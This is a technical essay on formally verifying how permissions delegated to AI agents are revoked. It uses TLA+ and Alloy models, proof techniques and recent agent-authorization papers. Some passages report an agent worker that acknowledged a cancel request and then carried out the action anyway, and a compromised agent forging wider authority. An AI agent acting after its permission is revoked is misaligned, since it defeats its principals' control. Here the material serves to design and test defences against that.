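The symbol `\A` means "for every" and `#` means "not equal to". With three calls, this model has 63 reachable states and no late calls. The "closing" status makes new calls fail the check while U waits. Without it, P could start each call before the previous one ended, and U might wait forever.

But U now has a weaker guarantee than before. A payment that passed its check just before she clicked can still go through after the click. The protocol ensures only that nothing happens after the confirmation, so an interface that displays "revoked" as soon as she clicks would be misleading.

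*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) develops this approach for agents whose tasks leave jobs, tokens and reservations behind at several services. Revocation starts with a "cut", after which the issuer grants or extends nothing under the old permission. Each service then sets up a "fence", after which it refuses any action that relies on that permission. The cut corresponds roughly to C0 in Liu, Yu and Zhang's terms, and the fence roughly to C4. An action that a service accepted before its fence may stand, but the service must provide a receipt for it.

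To separate the effects of the two measures, Zhu and Wang ran a worker process that already had an action scheduled when the revocation began. In every run, the worker acknowledged a cancel request and then tried the action anyway. The action went through in both runs with cancellation alone and in the only run with a cut but no fence. When there was both a cut and a fence, the service refused the action in both runs. This matters for MCP and A2A because their cancel requests ask a task to stop but don't guarantee that all the underlying work has stopped.

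A revocation may be incomplete even if every service reports that it has nothing pending. One service can report an empty queue just before it sends a message, and the receiving service can report an empty queue just before that message arrives. Zhu and Wang therefore require an account of every message between services. Their system returns one of three verdicts: the old permission can have no further effect, something is still live, or the evidence is insufficient. A timeout never changes either of the last two verdicts to the first.

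All 17 of their test cases ran locally, with harmless records in place of payments. Their proofs also assume a complete list of the services that the old permission could reach, which may be difficult to draw up for an agent that finds its own tools. (An agent with a second, independent source of authority may carry on, which is a question about the delegation graph more than about timing.)

### Accepting a stated delay

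The last repair changes the requirement rather than the system. If U revokes at time t, the new requirement allows a call to execute until t + D, for some stated delay D. AIP's short-lived tokens work this way, with a D of up to an hour.

A faster agent can do more harm during the delay. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares tokens to the copies of data that each processor keeps in its cache. Both go out of date when the original changes, and hardware designers have long experience of limiting the consequences. Parakhin simulated four strategies for an agent that makes 100 calls per tick, the simulator's unit of time. The network delay was 5 ticks, and the issuer revoked the permission at the start.

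| Strategy | How the agent loses access | Most calls after revocation | Simulated calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | The issuer notifies the agent at once | speed × network delay | 500 |
| Lazy | The agent's permission is checked every 23 ticks | speed × (network delay + interval) | 2,400 |
| Lease | The token expires after 60 ticks | speed × lifetime | 6,000 |
| Execution count | The token runs out after 50 calls | 50 | 50 |

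The execution count is the only strategy whose limit does not grow with the agent's speed. A revoked agent can make only the calls left on its token, at most n, before it must request a new token, which the issuer refuses. A smaller n is safer but requires the agent to contact the issuer more often, on 2% of calls at n = 50 and 10% at n = 10. AgentCap's banking token is the extreme case, with a budget of one call.

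The simulation adds little to the formulas because, with a constant speed and no randomness, 100 calls per tick for 60 ticks could only come to 6,000. One of the matches that Parakhin describes as exact is also doubtful. The prediction of 2,400 for the lazy strategy uses a network delay of 1 tick, but the scenario specifies 5, which would give a limit of 2,800. The simulated figure is below that limit but doesn't match it.

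The execution count lost its advantage in a second scenario, with ten slow agents and a chain of delegations. It let through 32.3 calls on average, compared with 29.9 for the lease and 14.9 for the eager strategy. The limit also applies to each permission separately, so several agents with a token each can exceed it together. Limiting the number of calls also doesn't limit the damage, since one large payment can be worse than fifty small ones.

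*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) cites Parakhin's result as a reason to check authority at every access, not only when a workflow starts. A workflow may then fail halfway and need to be partly undone. Checking at every access still doesn't remove the race in the first model, where P's call passed a fresh check one step before U revoked.

### Will the revocation ever take effect?

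A system that ignored every request to revoke would satisfy NoLateCall. If Revoke never happens, no call can come after it. To rule this out, the specification needs a liveness property:

```
grant = "closing" ~> grant = "revoked"
```

The arrow `~>` means that whenever the left side is true, the right side is true then or later. TLC would reject this property for the model as it stands, with a run in which U asks to revoke and nothing happens ever again. The next-state relation describes which steps may happen, as Lamport explains, and a separate fairness condition has to state which steps must. (For liveness errors, TLC doesn't guarantee the shortest run, according to the TLA+ Wiki's *Codebase Architecture Walkthrough*.)

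Weak fairness is the assumption that a step which stays possible forever eventually happens. The property above needs it for Revoke and for the Execute step of every call:

```
WF_vars(Revoke) /\ \A c \in Calls : WF_vars(Execute(c))
```

With this condition added to Spec, every pending call eventually finishes. No new calls can pass the check, so Revoke becomes possible, stays possible and eventually happens.

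The formula assumes that the bank finishes every payment it starts. If the bank's server hangs, U waits indefinitely. The gate could time out after a minute, but it would then have no record of whether the payment went through. Zhu and Wang's protocol depends on the same kind of assumption. Nine of its eleven assumptions are enough to show that the system never certifies an incomplete revocation. Showing that it ever certifies a complete one also requires the other two, including that every message is eventually delivered or definitely rejected.

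Lamport observes that engineers often leave out fairness conditions, because systems more often do something wrong than fail to do something. Leaving them out is risky for revocation, because a revocation notice that never arrives is a failure of the second kind.

No fairness condition can deliver a revocation to a gate that has permanently lost its connection. Liu, Yu and Zhang state that no protocol can guarantee that an unreachable gate will be notified of a change if messages may take arbitrarily long. The gate receives the same messages whether U has just revoked P's access or done nothing. If it accepts P's call, it does so in both cases, including the one where access has already been revoked. If it refuses, P loses access whenever the network fails, even when nobody has revoked anything.

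A designer can divide the harm between U and P, for example by having the gate refuse all calls after thirty seconds without news from the issuer. This guarantees U a limit on the delay, provided the gate's clock is accurate, and lets P work through short interruptions. With an execution count, the limit is a number of calls instead of seconds. U gets immediate revocation only if the gate asks the issuer about every call and refuses when it gets no answer. Even then, the issuer must delay the revocation until the call has finished, or the original race returns.

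### How large a model can TLC check?

The first specification is small enough to count by hand. Before the delegation, there is one state. While the delegation is live, each call is new, checked or done, which gives 3ᵏ states for k calls. After the revocation, each call is new, checked, done in time or done late, which gives 4ᵏ. The total is

1 + 3ᵏ + 4ᵏ

This comes to 8 states for one call, 92 for three and about 1.1 million for ten. Each additional call multiplies the total by nearly four, so fifteen calls produce about 1.09 billion states. The largest state space TLC had checked when Lamport and colleagues wrote in 2002 was about 900 million states. Computers have improved since then, but twenty calls would produce about 1.1 trillion. This growth is known as state explosion. Adding to any part of the model, such as with a second permission, another gate or a network that can reorder messages,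 multiplies the number of states again.

TLC can avoid some of this repetition. The calls in this model are interchangeable, so only the number pending matters. If the user tells TLC about this symmetry, the 1.1 million states for ten calls shrink to 353. This does not work when the calls differ, for instance in the amount of money. TLC can also spread the search over many computers, which *TLA+ Model Checking Made Symbolic* calls only a partial remedy. According to the same paper, users would still rather run TLC for days than write a proof.

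People who use TLC therefore check small instances and hope that any error shows up in one. This works well for the revocation race, which a single call can expose, but some errors appear only in larger instances. Lamport and colleagues used TLA+ on the protocols that keep processors' caches consistent, the hardware problem from which Parakhin borrows. For one processor family, the largest instance they could feasibly check had three processors, one cache line and two data values. It had about 12 million states, and checking it took several days at first. In an earlier protocol, they had found a real error whose simplest scenario needed four processors, two memory locations and more than 15 messages. They found it while writing a proof by hand, and believed that an instance large enough to show it would have had too many states for any model checker.

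Parakhin names a TLA+ specification as the main next step for the revocation work, so the four strategies have been evaluated only through a simulation and short written arguments.

### Amazon's experience

The best-known evidence that this kind of search finds errors other methods miss comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) describes DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Its engineer had already tested the code with simulated network failures and long stress tests, and had written informal proofs that uncovered several bugs. He then wrote a TLA+ specification in a couple of weeks and ran TLC on ten servers.

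TLC found an error that could lose data if failures and recoveries happened in a particular order. The shortest run that showed it had 35 steps, compared with four for the revocation race above. Extensive design reviews, code reviews and testing had not found it.

In another case at AWS, the team had found an error after months of testing. An engineer new to TLA+ spent two weeks learning the language and writing a specification, and TLC then found the same error in seconds. The team had already designed and reviewed a fix, but TLC showed that the error could still happen in a different way. A stronger fix then passed TLC's check.

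By 2015, seven teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems, and AWS (2023) later counted more than 100 TLA+ models in its code repositories. These are reports by enthusiasts about their own projects. Nobody spent the same number of weeks on additional testing for comparison, although the DynamoDB engineer was convinced that additional conventional work would not have found his bug.

TLA+ can express a maximum response time, but Newcombe and colleagues did not use it to check time limits. They considered such limits unrealistic because the disks, operating systems and networks underneath AWS do not guarantee them. A promise that every revocation reaches every gate within five seconds is unrealistic for the same reason, but a gate needs only a working clock to refuse calls when it has received no messages for five seconds.

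## What can Alloy establish about who holds authority?

A revocation that takes effect instantly can still remove permissions from the wrong agents. The TLA+ models had only one delegation, so revoking it could only affect P. Suppose U delegates "pay" to P and to a second agent, Q, and both delegate it to W. If U revokes P's permission, W arguably should keep its own, because Q also granted it. Whether W keeps it depends on the policy and the shape of the delegation graph, not on the order of events.

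Alloy is a language for describing structures such as graphs. Its tool, the Alloy Analyzer, searches for structures that break a stated rule. Daniel Jackson proposed the language at MIT in the late 1990s, according to Practical Alloy's *About Alloy*.

### Sets, relations and facts

An Alloy model consists of sets and relations between their members. The model below has a set of principals and one relation, `gives`, which links each principal to those it has delegated "pay" to.

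```
sig Principal { gives: set Principal }
one sig U extends Principal {}

fact NoSelfDelegation { no p: Principal | p in p.gives }
fact NothingAboveU { no gives.U }
```

The keyword `sig` declares a set, and `one sig U` declares a set with exactly one member. Every principal other than U is an agent. The dot traverses a relation, so `p.gives` is everyone p delegates to, and `gives.p` is everyone who delegates to p. A star means any number of steps, including none, so `U.*gives` is U and everyone reachable from U through a chain of delegations.

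A fact is a condition that Alloy assumes, and an assertion is a condition that it checks. Jackson's *Alloy* (2019) explains that the `check` command searches for a counterexample, which here is a graph that satisfies every fact but breaks the assertion. The `run` command searches for any graph that satisfies the facts.

Both commands need a bound. With `for 5`, Alloy considers up to five principals. Without self-delegation, five principals have 5 × 4 = 20 possible delegations, and each is either present or absent, which gives

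2²⁰ = 1,048,576 graphs

Nobody delegates to U, which rules out four of the delegations and leaves 2¹⁶ = 65,536 graphs. A computer could try all of these one by one, but the number of possibilities soon becomes too large for that. In Jackson's example, a small design with five relations among five objects has about 10³⁷ possible states.

Alloy translates the question into a satisfiability (SAT) problem. Each possible delegation becomes a variable that is true or false. The facts and the negation of the assertion become one large formula, and a SAT solver looks for values that make the formula true. If it finds some, they describe a counterexample. If it shows that none exist, no graph within the bound breaks the assertion. Solvers usually need to examine only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Unlike TLC's breadth-first search, Alloy's search doesn't guarantee the smallest counterexample,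 but the graphs usually have few arrows because the solver tends to try "false" before "true".

### An agent with two delegators

A simple way to revoke a delegation is to remove the agent that received it and everyone below that agent. This tree-style revocation would remove both P and W when U revokes P's permission. The following assertion claims that it always removes the right agents:

```
fun lost [x, y: Principal]: set Principal {
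  U.*gives - U.*(gives - x->y)
}

assert TreeRevocationIsExact {
  all x: U.*gives, y: x.gives | y.*gives = lost[x, y]
}
check TreeRevocationIsExact for 5
```

The function `lost` returns everyone U can reach only through the delegation from x to y. The assertion fails, for example, on the graph with P, Q and W, where tree-style revocation removes {P, W} but `lost` contains only P. It also fails with only three principals if U delegates to W directly as well as through P.

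Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose the same subtraction as the rule for revoking delegations between agents. For a delegation e in a graph G, the agents to remove are

T(e, G) = reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ {e})

where reach(G) is everyone at the end of a chain from a root. In the example, reach(G) is {U, P, Q, W}. Without U → P it is {U, Q, W}, so only P loses its authority.

A hand proof shows that the rule removes exactly those agents whose every chain from a root used e. If removing e makes an agent unreachable, all its chains used e. Conversely, if all its chains used e, removing e breaks them all. Applying the rule requires only two searches of the graph, and took about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents.

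The rule applies to one permission at a time. If W has "pay" only from P and "read" only from Q, revoking P's authority should remove "pay" and leave "read". The rule also assumes that one valid chain is enough. If a policy requires both P and Q to authorize W, revoking P's authority should disable W, but the formula would leave it active. If U revokes P's authority because someone has stolen P's key, U may well want to cancel everything P ever passed on, which is a different operation.

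To compare revocation methods, Liu, Yu and Jiang recorded agents' delegations in LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input, 20 times each, and found an agent with several delegators in 13 of the 25. They then replayed 1,960 withdrawals of a single delegation. Tree-style revocation removed exactly the right agents in only 35.7%. In 320 selected withdrawals where a shared agent still had another delegator, tree-style revocation wrongly removed that agent every time, while VERA's rule always kept it. Revocation that stopped at the boundary of one organisation left some agents active in all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have crossed the boundary.

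VERA was certain to get a perfect score because its rule defines the right answer in this comparison. The repeats were deterministic, so the 1,960 withdrawals are probably 98 different ones, each repeated 20 times. For claims about graphs, the paper therefore uses the 25 combinations as its unit. On that basis, tree-style revocation removes too much for an average of 46.9% of delegations, with a 95% confidence interval from 29.3% to 64.8%. The workflows were controlled examples, so this figure doesn't show how common the problem is in production.

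Revoking two delegations at once can go wrong if a program works out the effect of each revocation separately from the original graph and then combines the results. In the example, revoking either P → W or Q → W alone leaves W with the other delegation, so the program would remove nobody, although W has lost both its sources. This shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of 39,991 sets of revocations in random graphs. VERA handles all the revocations together. Processing them one after the other would also work if the program updated the graph after each one.

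All of this is exact only for the graph the verifier has seen. Whoever issues a revocation could hide Q's delegation to make W look cut off. VERA therefore requires the organisation that runs W to sign a complete list of the delegations W has accepted. The prototype rejected all 260 replayed attacks that left out a delegation. The prototype does not address revocations that arrive late, which are a timing problem.

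### Two agents that authorize each other

A gate that traces every permission back to U has to look at the whole chain. It is cheaper to check only that somebody who delegated to the agent is still authorized. Alloy can represent the agents that such a gate accepts as a subset of the principals:

```
sig Accepted in Principal {}

fact LocalRule {
  U in Accepted
  all p: Principal - U |
    p in Accepted iff some (gives.p & Accepted)
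}

assert TracesToU { Accepted in U.*gives }
check TracesToU for 5
```

The symbol `&` means the members two sets share. The rule accepts an agent exactly when at least one of its delegators is accepted. This check also fails. The counterexample is the circle that attenuation alone could not rule out, in which P and W delegate to each other and U no longer delegates to anybody. All three are in `Accepted`, but U cannot reach P or W.

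With only U, P and W, the SAT problem is small enough to write out. Let uP mean that U delegates to P, let wP mean that W delegates to P, and so on, and let aP and aW mean that the gate accepts P and W. The local rule becomes

aP ⇔ uP ∨ (aW ∧ wP)

aW ⇔ uW ∨ (aP ∧ pW)

A counterexample has to satisfy both lines and contain an accepted agent that U cannot reach. For P, that condition is

aP ∧ ¬(uP ∨ (uW ∧ wP))

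The solver can set uP and uW to false and every other variable to true. P and W are then each accepted because of the other.

The local rule also holds if the gate accepts neither agent, so it permits two answers for the same graph. The gate's answer depends on what it accepted earlier. It accepted both agents before U revoked P's permission, so it still accepts both.

Of the 16 possible graphs for U and two agents, only this one breaks the assertion. For U and four agents, 5,569 of the 65,536 graphs do, or about 8.5%. A random graph generator would probably produce one of these within a few dozen attempts. Handwritten tests could easily miss them all, because people tend to draw chains and trees, which contain no loops.

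The obvious repair replaces the local rule with reachability from the root:

```
fact TraceBack { Accepted = U.*gives }
```

The assertion now passes only because it repeats part of the fact, so the check no longer tests anything about the design. The gate's code now has to compute `U.*gives` correctly.

A number like AgentCap's remaining depth allows a local repair, in which the gate accepts an agent only if some accepted delegator has a greater depth. P and W can then no longer support each other, since each would need a greater depth than the other, and longer loops fail for the same reason. From any accepted agent, a chain of accepted delegators with increasing depth never returns to the same agent, so with finitely many agents it must end at U.

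### Facts that make a check pass

A modeller who sees the loop could also respond by forbidding it:

```
fact NoLoops { no p: Principal | p in p.^gives }
```

The symbol `^` means one or more steps. With this fact, `TracesToU` passes even under the local rule, because the model contains no loops. The gate is unchanged, so the real system is safe only if some code prevents loops. When W delegates to P, that code has to detect that P is already above W. If P and W run on different machines, each might add its half of the loop before it receives a record of the other's.

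Liu, Yu and Jiang also assume a graph without loops, and treat repeated work as a series of separate events so that each recorded graph satisfies the assumption. They extracted 47 workflow graphs from 28 open-source applications. Of these, 29 contained a loop, and they replayed revocations only on the other 18. The graphs show how work moves between agents, so a loop doesn't necessarily mean that anyone delegated a permission back, but the number of loops still makes `NoLoops` look like a risky assumption. VERA's formula doesn't need it, because the proof that the formula removes the right agents doesn't depend on the graph having no loops.

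Some facts are harmless because they only describe the world. Jackson modelled how web browsers track the origin of a request, and his first check produced a counterexample in which a response contained the request it was answering. That can't happen, so he added a fact to exclude it. `NoLoops`, by contrast, describes something a programmer has to enforce. Jackson warns that "every assumption you make is a risk" and advises assuming as little as possible about the environment.

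Facts can also contradict each other. Suppose the modeller wants every permission to come from somewhere and adds this:

```
fact EveryoneHasADelegator { all p: Principal | some gives.p }
```

This fact conflicts with `NothingAboveU`, because U is also a principal and has no delegator under `NothingAboveU`. No graph can satisfy both facts. A counterexample has to satisfy every fact, so no assertion can have one, and every check passes, even a check of the assertion that U doesn't exist.

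The way to detect this is to ask for an example:

```
run {} for 5
```

The empty braces add no condition, so the command succeeds if at least one graph satisfies the facts. Here it finds none, so the passing checks are worthless.

Finding an instance isn't enough, however, because the facts may still exclude the cases of interest. Suppose the model contains a fact that every principal has at most one delegator. `run {}` then finds plenty of graphs, and `TreeRevocationIsExact` passes, because the graphs contain no shared agents. A more specific request exposes this:

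```
run { some p: Principal | not lone gives.p } for 5
```

The keyword `lone` means "at most one", so the command looks for an agent with two or more delegators. If Alloy finds none, the check has covered only delegation trees. The designer may have intended this. Liu, Yu and Jiang describe a proposal, the Agent Passport System, in which each delegation has a single parent, so tree-style revocation is right for it. But the code then has to refuse a second delegator for any agent. It seems sensible to run at least one search per assertion for the situation the assertion is supposed to make safe.

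Jackson writes that Alloy's developers underestimated how useful such examples would be. Examples can also help in choosing between rules. *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates* (2025) presents a prototype that takes several candidate conditions and generates Alloy `run` commands whose examples distinguish them. The loop between P and W would be an example that distinguishes the local rule from reachability.

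### Is a small bound enough?

A check with a bound of five covers every graph with up to five principals and no larger ones. The justification for relying on it is the small-scope hypothesis, that most bugs have a small counterexample ("scope" is Alloy's word for the bound). According to Jackson, many case studies have confirmed this hypothesis by repeating an analysis with various bounds and finding that a small one would have caught every bug discovered. But a bug that appears only in large structures would probably not have been discovered, which weakens this evidence.

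Experiments with deliberate bugs avoid part of this problem. In *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, Marinov, Andoni and colleagues made small changes to correct programs and ran the altered programs on every valid input up to a given size. For a search tree, inputs of up to five elements executed every statement, but catching every change that affected the program's behaviour required inputs of up to six. So the hypothesis held, although someone who stopped when every statement had run would have missed some of these changes. The changes were to the code of standard data structures, and may not resemble the mistakes people make when they design a protocol.

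*Automated Verification of Monotonic Data Structure Traversals in C* (2025) suggests that bugs often appear in small cases because many programs do essentially the same thing on a smaller version of the input, so a large failure can shrink to a small one. This holds for the loop. If five agents can authorize each other in a circle, so can two, and a bound of three principals already exposes the mistake. A proof that all programs of a certain form are correct if they are correct up to some size is a goal of the paper's research, but it hasn't yet been achieved.

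The argument breaks down when a design contains a number of its own. Suppose U revokes all her delegations, and agents forward the notice to everyone they delegated to, but the software drops a notice after four hops. The claim that everyone gets the notice is

```
assert EveryoneNotified {
  U.^gives in U.gives + U.gives.gives
    + U.gives.gives.gives + U.gives.gives.gives.gives
}
```

With a bound of five, the check passes because a chain from U through four agents has only four hops. With a bound of six, it fails because U can delegate to a chain of five agents, and the last one never learns of the revocation. The modeller could choose a bound above every such limit in the design, if the limits are known and small. Regehr, writing about software testing, likewise describes a class of bugs that small test cases don't trigger.

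Jackson describes a web security study that is closer to authorization. Researchers at Berkeley and Stanford modelled five mechanisms, including a login protocol used at several universities. They confirmed two known vulnerabilities and discovered three new ones. Alloy found each within two minutes, with a bound of eight.

### How Zave used Alloy on Chord

Alloy's best-known result concerns Chord, a protocol for storing data across many computers. The computers form a ring, and each keeps pointers to the next few members so that the ring can repair itself when some fail. Chord's designers advertised its "provable correctness" when they introduced it in 2001, in what became one of the most cited papers in computer science.

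*Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord* (Zave, 2012) described the Chord protocol in about 100 lines of Alloy and showed that it wasn't correct. The original version can violate each of the seven properties that its designers had listed as invariants. In one counterexample, two computers form a ring, two more join, and the new ones then fail. Each of the original computers falls back on its second pointer, and the network splits into two rings that can never reconnect.

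Zave found these runs by combining Alloy with analysis by hand, because Alloy could only search for runs of fewer than five events and a typical counterexample had 20. She would propose an invariant, and Alloy would find a single event that broke it. She then had to decide whether the state before that event could ever occur. When she couldn't tell, she worked backwards by hand from the broken state to the start. Alloy could then confirm the whole run, since checking a given run requires no search.

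Her repairs also show how a proof can depend on an assumption. Zave (2015) proved a corrected version with Alloy's help, but assumed that a small group of members would never leave. *Reasoning about Identifier Spaces* (Zave, 2016) instead required a minimum number of well-established members, any of which could fail as long as enough others remained. An operator still has to make sure that enough of these members remain and that no computer loses all its live successors at once.

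For this last version, Zave checked every network with up to nine nodes and up to three successor pointers each, and wrote an informal proof for networks of any size. In drafts with two pointers, going from five nodes to six revealed many new counterexamples, but going to seven or more revealed no others. Someone who had stopped at five would therefore have trusted a faulty design. The informal proof also had a faulty step, which Zave later corrected in an erratum to *How to Make Chord Correct*.

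Critics replied that programmers had already fixed the obvious flaws, and that the others would rarely matter. Zave answered that some published code still contained the flaws. It remains unclear how much trouble they caused in practice. According to Zave, though, her work on Chord convinced developers at Amazon that formal methods could help with real distributed systems.

### Change over time in Alloy 6

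The versions of Alloy that Zave used for these studies had no built-in notion of time, so she had to describe the sequence of states herself. Alloy 6 adds one. A modeller can write `var gives` to let the delegations change, and `gives'` for their value in the next state, much as in TLA+. Revoking x's delegation to y is then

```
gives' = gives - x->y
```

This makes it possible to check how a loop comes about. Suppose an accepted principal can delegate to any agent, which the gate then accepts, and anyone can revoke a delegation they have made. The gate drops an agent once none of its delegators is accepted. The following run ends with two agents that the gate will never drop:

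| Step | Delegations afterwards | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | U |
| U delegates to P | U → P | U, P |
| P delegates to W | U → P, P → W | U, P, W |
| W delegates to P | U → P, P → W, W → P | U, P, W |
| U revokes P's delegation | P → W, W → P | U, P, W |

Alloy 6 checks runs of up to ten steps by default, according to its documentation. That is plenty for this loop, but it would have missed the 35-step error in DynamoDB. The user can raise the limit, or use an additional model checker to cover runs of every length. The unlimited search may take very long or run out of memory, and the documentation recommends it only for small models, after the bounded search has stopped finding counterexamples.

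Alloy and TLA+ differ less than they used to because both can now check the order of events. The choice depends more on which part of the protocol is complicated. Alloy makes it easy to write "reachable from U" and to search every possible starting graph, which suits questions about shared agents and loops. TLC suits the revocation race better, since the graph there is a single arrow. Even without a limit on steps, an Alloy check covers only as many principals as its bound allows.

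## When does a check become a proof?

When TLC or the Alloy Analyzer finds no violation, the result applies only to the sizes the tool searched, so the forwarding example in Alloy could pass with five principals and fail with six. A proof covers every size, so it needs an argument as well as a search.

The vocabulary makes it easy to confuse the two. TLA+ has a keyword, `THEOREM`, and many specifications end with a line like this:

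```
THEOREM Spec => []NoLateCall
```

The symbol `[]` means "always". TLC takes the properties to check from a separate configuration and tests them on the finite instance described there, so it does not prove this line. A "theorem" in a paper may therefore be a statement for which a search with three agents found no counterexample. Readers can usually tell by looking for limits on the number of agents, permissions or steps.

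### One induction for chains of any length

Let S₀ be the root's scope and Sₙ the scope after n delegations. Suppose the gate accepts a chain only if every issued scope is a subset of its parent's, so Sᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Sᵢ at every hop. The claim is that Sₙ ⊆ S₀ for every n.

- With no delegations, the claim is S₀ ⊆ S₀, which is true.
- Suppose the claim is true for n delegations, and someone adds one more. Then Sₙ₊₁ ⊆ Sₙ and Sₙ ⊆ S₀, so every permission in Sₙ₊₁ is also in S₀.

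These two steps cover chains of any length with any number of permissions. Testing every combination for just four principals and five permissions took more than a million cases.

The argument works because an issued scope never changes, but a principal's current scope can. If U revokes P's "pay" permission, P's scope shrinks, and the requirement S ⊆ scope(P) fails if P's delegation of "pay" to W is still active. Delegation steps preserve attenuation, but a revocation step can break it unless that step also disables W's delegation.

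The appendix of *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) adds an attacker to this kind of argument. Suppose a compromised agent issues a certificate with more authority than its own. The verifier compares it with the agent's own certificate. The agent's parent signed that certificate, so the attacker cannot widen it without the parent's key. If the attacker has that key too, the argument repeats one level up, until it reaches an uncompromised ancestor that is not an agent. The proof assumes that nobody can forge a signature. The same appendix proves that a chain starting at depth d has at most d levels of agents, because the remaining depth must fall at every hop.

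### Why revocation needs a stronger invariant

Induction also works on the steps of a run. An invariant is inductive if it is true at the start and every possible step preserves it. To prove NoLateCall, one needs a statement Inv with three properties:

Init ⇒ Inv

Inv ∧ Next ⇒ Inv′

Inv ⇒ NoLateCall

In the TLA+ model where U asks to revoke and the gate waits for pending calls to finish, NoLateCall itself does not work as Inv. It is true in a state where the grant is "revoked", call c1 is "checked" and `late` is empty, but the next step can execute c1 and make it false.

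The protocol is correct all the same, because it can never reach that state. The trouble is that NoLateCall covers only finished calls, so it doesn't rule out a pending call after the revocation. The stronger invariant does:

```
Inv == /\ late = {}
       /\ grant = "revoked" =>
            \A c \in Calls : call[c] # "checked"
```

Inv is true at the start, and every step preserves it:

| Step | Why Inv remains true |
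|---|---|
| Delegate, Check, Ask | The grant is not "revoked" afterwards, and `late` does not change. |
| Revoke | This step requires that no call is "checked", and `late` does not change. |
| Execute | This step requires a "checked" call, so by Inv the grant is not "revoked". The call is on time, and `late` stays empty. |

TLC found no late call among the 63 states for three calls. Nothing in the table depends on the number of calls, so this argument rules out late calls for any number of them.

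The argument also finds the race in the original model. There, U can revoke while a call is "checked", so the Revoke step breaks the second line of Inv. When the check and the payment are a single step, no call is ever pending, and NoLateCall is inductive without any addition. For a protocol with many delegations, the second line becomes a condition on every pending action α:

Used(α) ∩ Revoked = ∅

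A designer still has to make Revoke a single step in the real system, so that no new call can start between the check for pending calls and the revocation. Zhu and Wang do this with a database transaction that issues the certificate of completed revocation and changes the recorded status from "draining" to "quiescent". If the issuer repeats an identical request, it gets the same certificate. Once the revocation is complete, the system rejects a request under a new identifier, and a policy change requires a new cut and new evidence.

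Finding the invariant is usually the hard part. When a step fails to preserve it, either the protocol has a bug or the invariant is missing a condition, and the failed step alone doesn't show which. Zave faced the same question with Chord.

### TLAPS, Apalache and cutoffs

The TLA+ proof system, TLAPS, checks proofs that people write in TLA+. For the model above, a proof would look roughly like this:

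```
THEOREM Safe == Spec => []NoLateCall
<1>1. Init => Inv
      BY DEF Init, Inv
<1>2. Inv /\ [Next]_vars => Inv'
      BY DEF Inv, Next, vars, Delegate, Check,
             Ask, Revoke, Execute
<1>3. Inv => NoLateCall
      BY DEF Inv, NoLateCall
<1>4. QED
      BY <1>1, <1>2, <1>3, PTL DEF Spec
```

Each `BY` line lists the facts and definitions that TLAPS may use for that step. TLAPS passes the steps to automatic provers, and `PTL` calls a prover for the logic of "always" and "eventually". To get a proof that covers any set of calls, the user has to invent `Inv` and split any step that is too large for the provers into smaller ones.

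*TLA+ Model Checking Made Symbolic* introduced Apalache, which requires less work. Apalache turns a TLA+ model into a formula for a solver, much as Alloy does, and normally checks runs up to a chosen number of steps. It can also check an inductive invariant by starting from every state that satisfies Inv, including unreachable ones, and taking one step. This establishes the invariant for runs of any length, but the user must still fix the number of calls.

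| Method | Length of runs covered | Number of calls or principals |
|---|---|---|
| TLC | Any, if the search finishes | Fixed |
| Alloy 6 | Ten steps by default | Up to the bound |
| Apalache, searching from the start | Up to a chosen number | Fixed |
| Apalache, with an inductive invariant | Any | Fixed |
| TLAPS | Any | Any |

A cutoff theorem can turn a small check into a proof. It guarantees that a protocol of a certain kind is correct at every size if it is correct up to a stated size, the cutoff. A cutoff has to be proved, unlike the small-scope hypothesis behind Alloy, which is a rule of thumb. In 1995, Emerson and Namjoshi proved small cutoffs for rings of identical processes that pass a token.

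The revocation model has a cutoff of one call, meaning that if TLC finds no late call with Calls = {c1}, there is none with any number of calls. If a run with many calls contains a late call c, we can delete every step that belongs to another call. The remaining steps are still a legal run, because no step of c depends on another call and removing pending calls never blocks Revoke. Since c is still late in this shorter run, TLC would have found a late call when it checked the model with one call.

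That argument fails when calls share something. A one-time approval can be used twice only if there are at least two calls, so a check with one call would always pass. For a token that permits 50 calls, an instance needs at least 51 calls to show an error.

### Can an algorithm decide whether a permission leaks?

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) shows that no tool can determine, for every authorization policy, whether a given agent could ever obtain a given permission.

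They described a system as a table with a row for each subject, a column for each object, and a set of rights in each cell. A command tests whether certain rights are in certain cells. If they are, it adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell that did not have it.

Such commands can imitate any computer program. Each subject represents one square of a Turing machine's tape, the rights in the table record the symbols and the machine's position, and creating a subject lengthens the tape. The designer can arrange for a particular right to appear only when the machine halts. An algorithm that detected every leak would also decide whether any given program halts, which Turing had proved impossible.

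The result rules out a single algorithm that works for all systems, but it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular protocol. Restricted systems are also easier. If commands cannot create anything, the number of possible tables is finite, so a search must eventually end, though it could take longer than a lifetime. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also found an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only a single change.

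The take-grant model restricts the rules further. A subject with a "take" right over another can take its rights, and a subject with a "grant" right can pass its own rights to the other. Jones, Lipton and Snyder showed in 1976 that an algorithm can decide, in time proportional to the size of the graph, whether a right can reach a subject. In this model, if P may grant rights to W, then W can also pass its own rights to P if both cooperate. P creates a new object and lets W grant rights to it, W grants them, and P takes them from the object. A policy that allows delegation from P to W may therefore not stop rights from flowing back.

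Attenuation makes part of the question easy. If every rule that grants "pay" requires the granter to hold it, then no agent can obtain "pay" unless a root had it. Another induction on steps proves this, whatever other conditions the rules contain.

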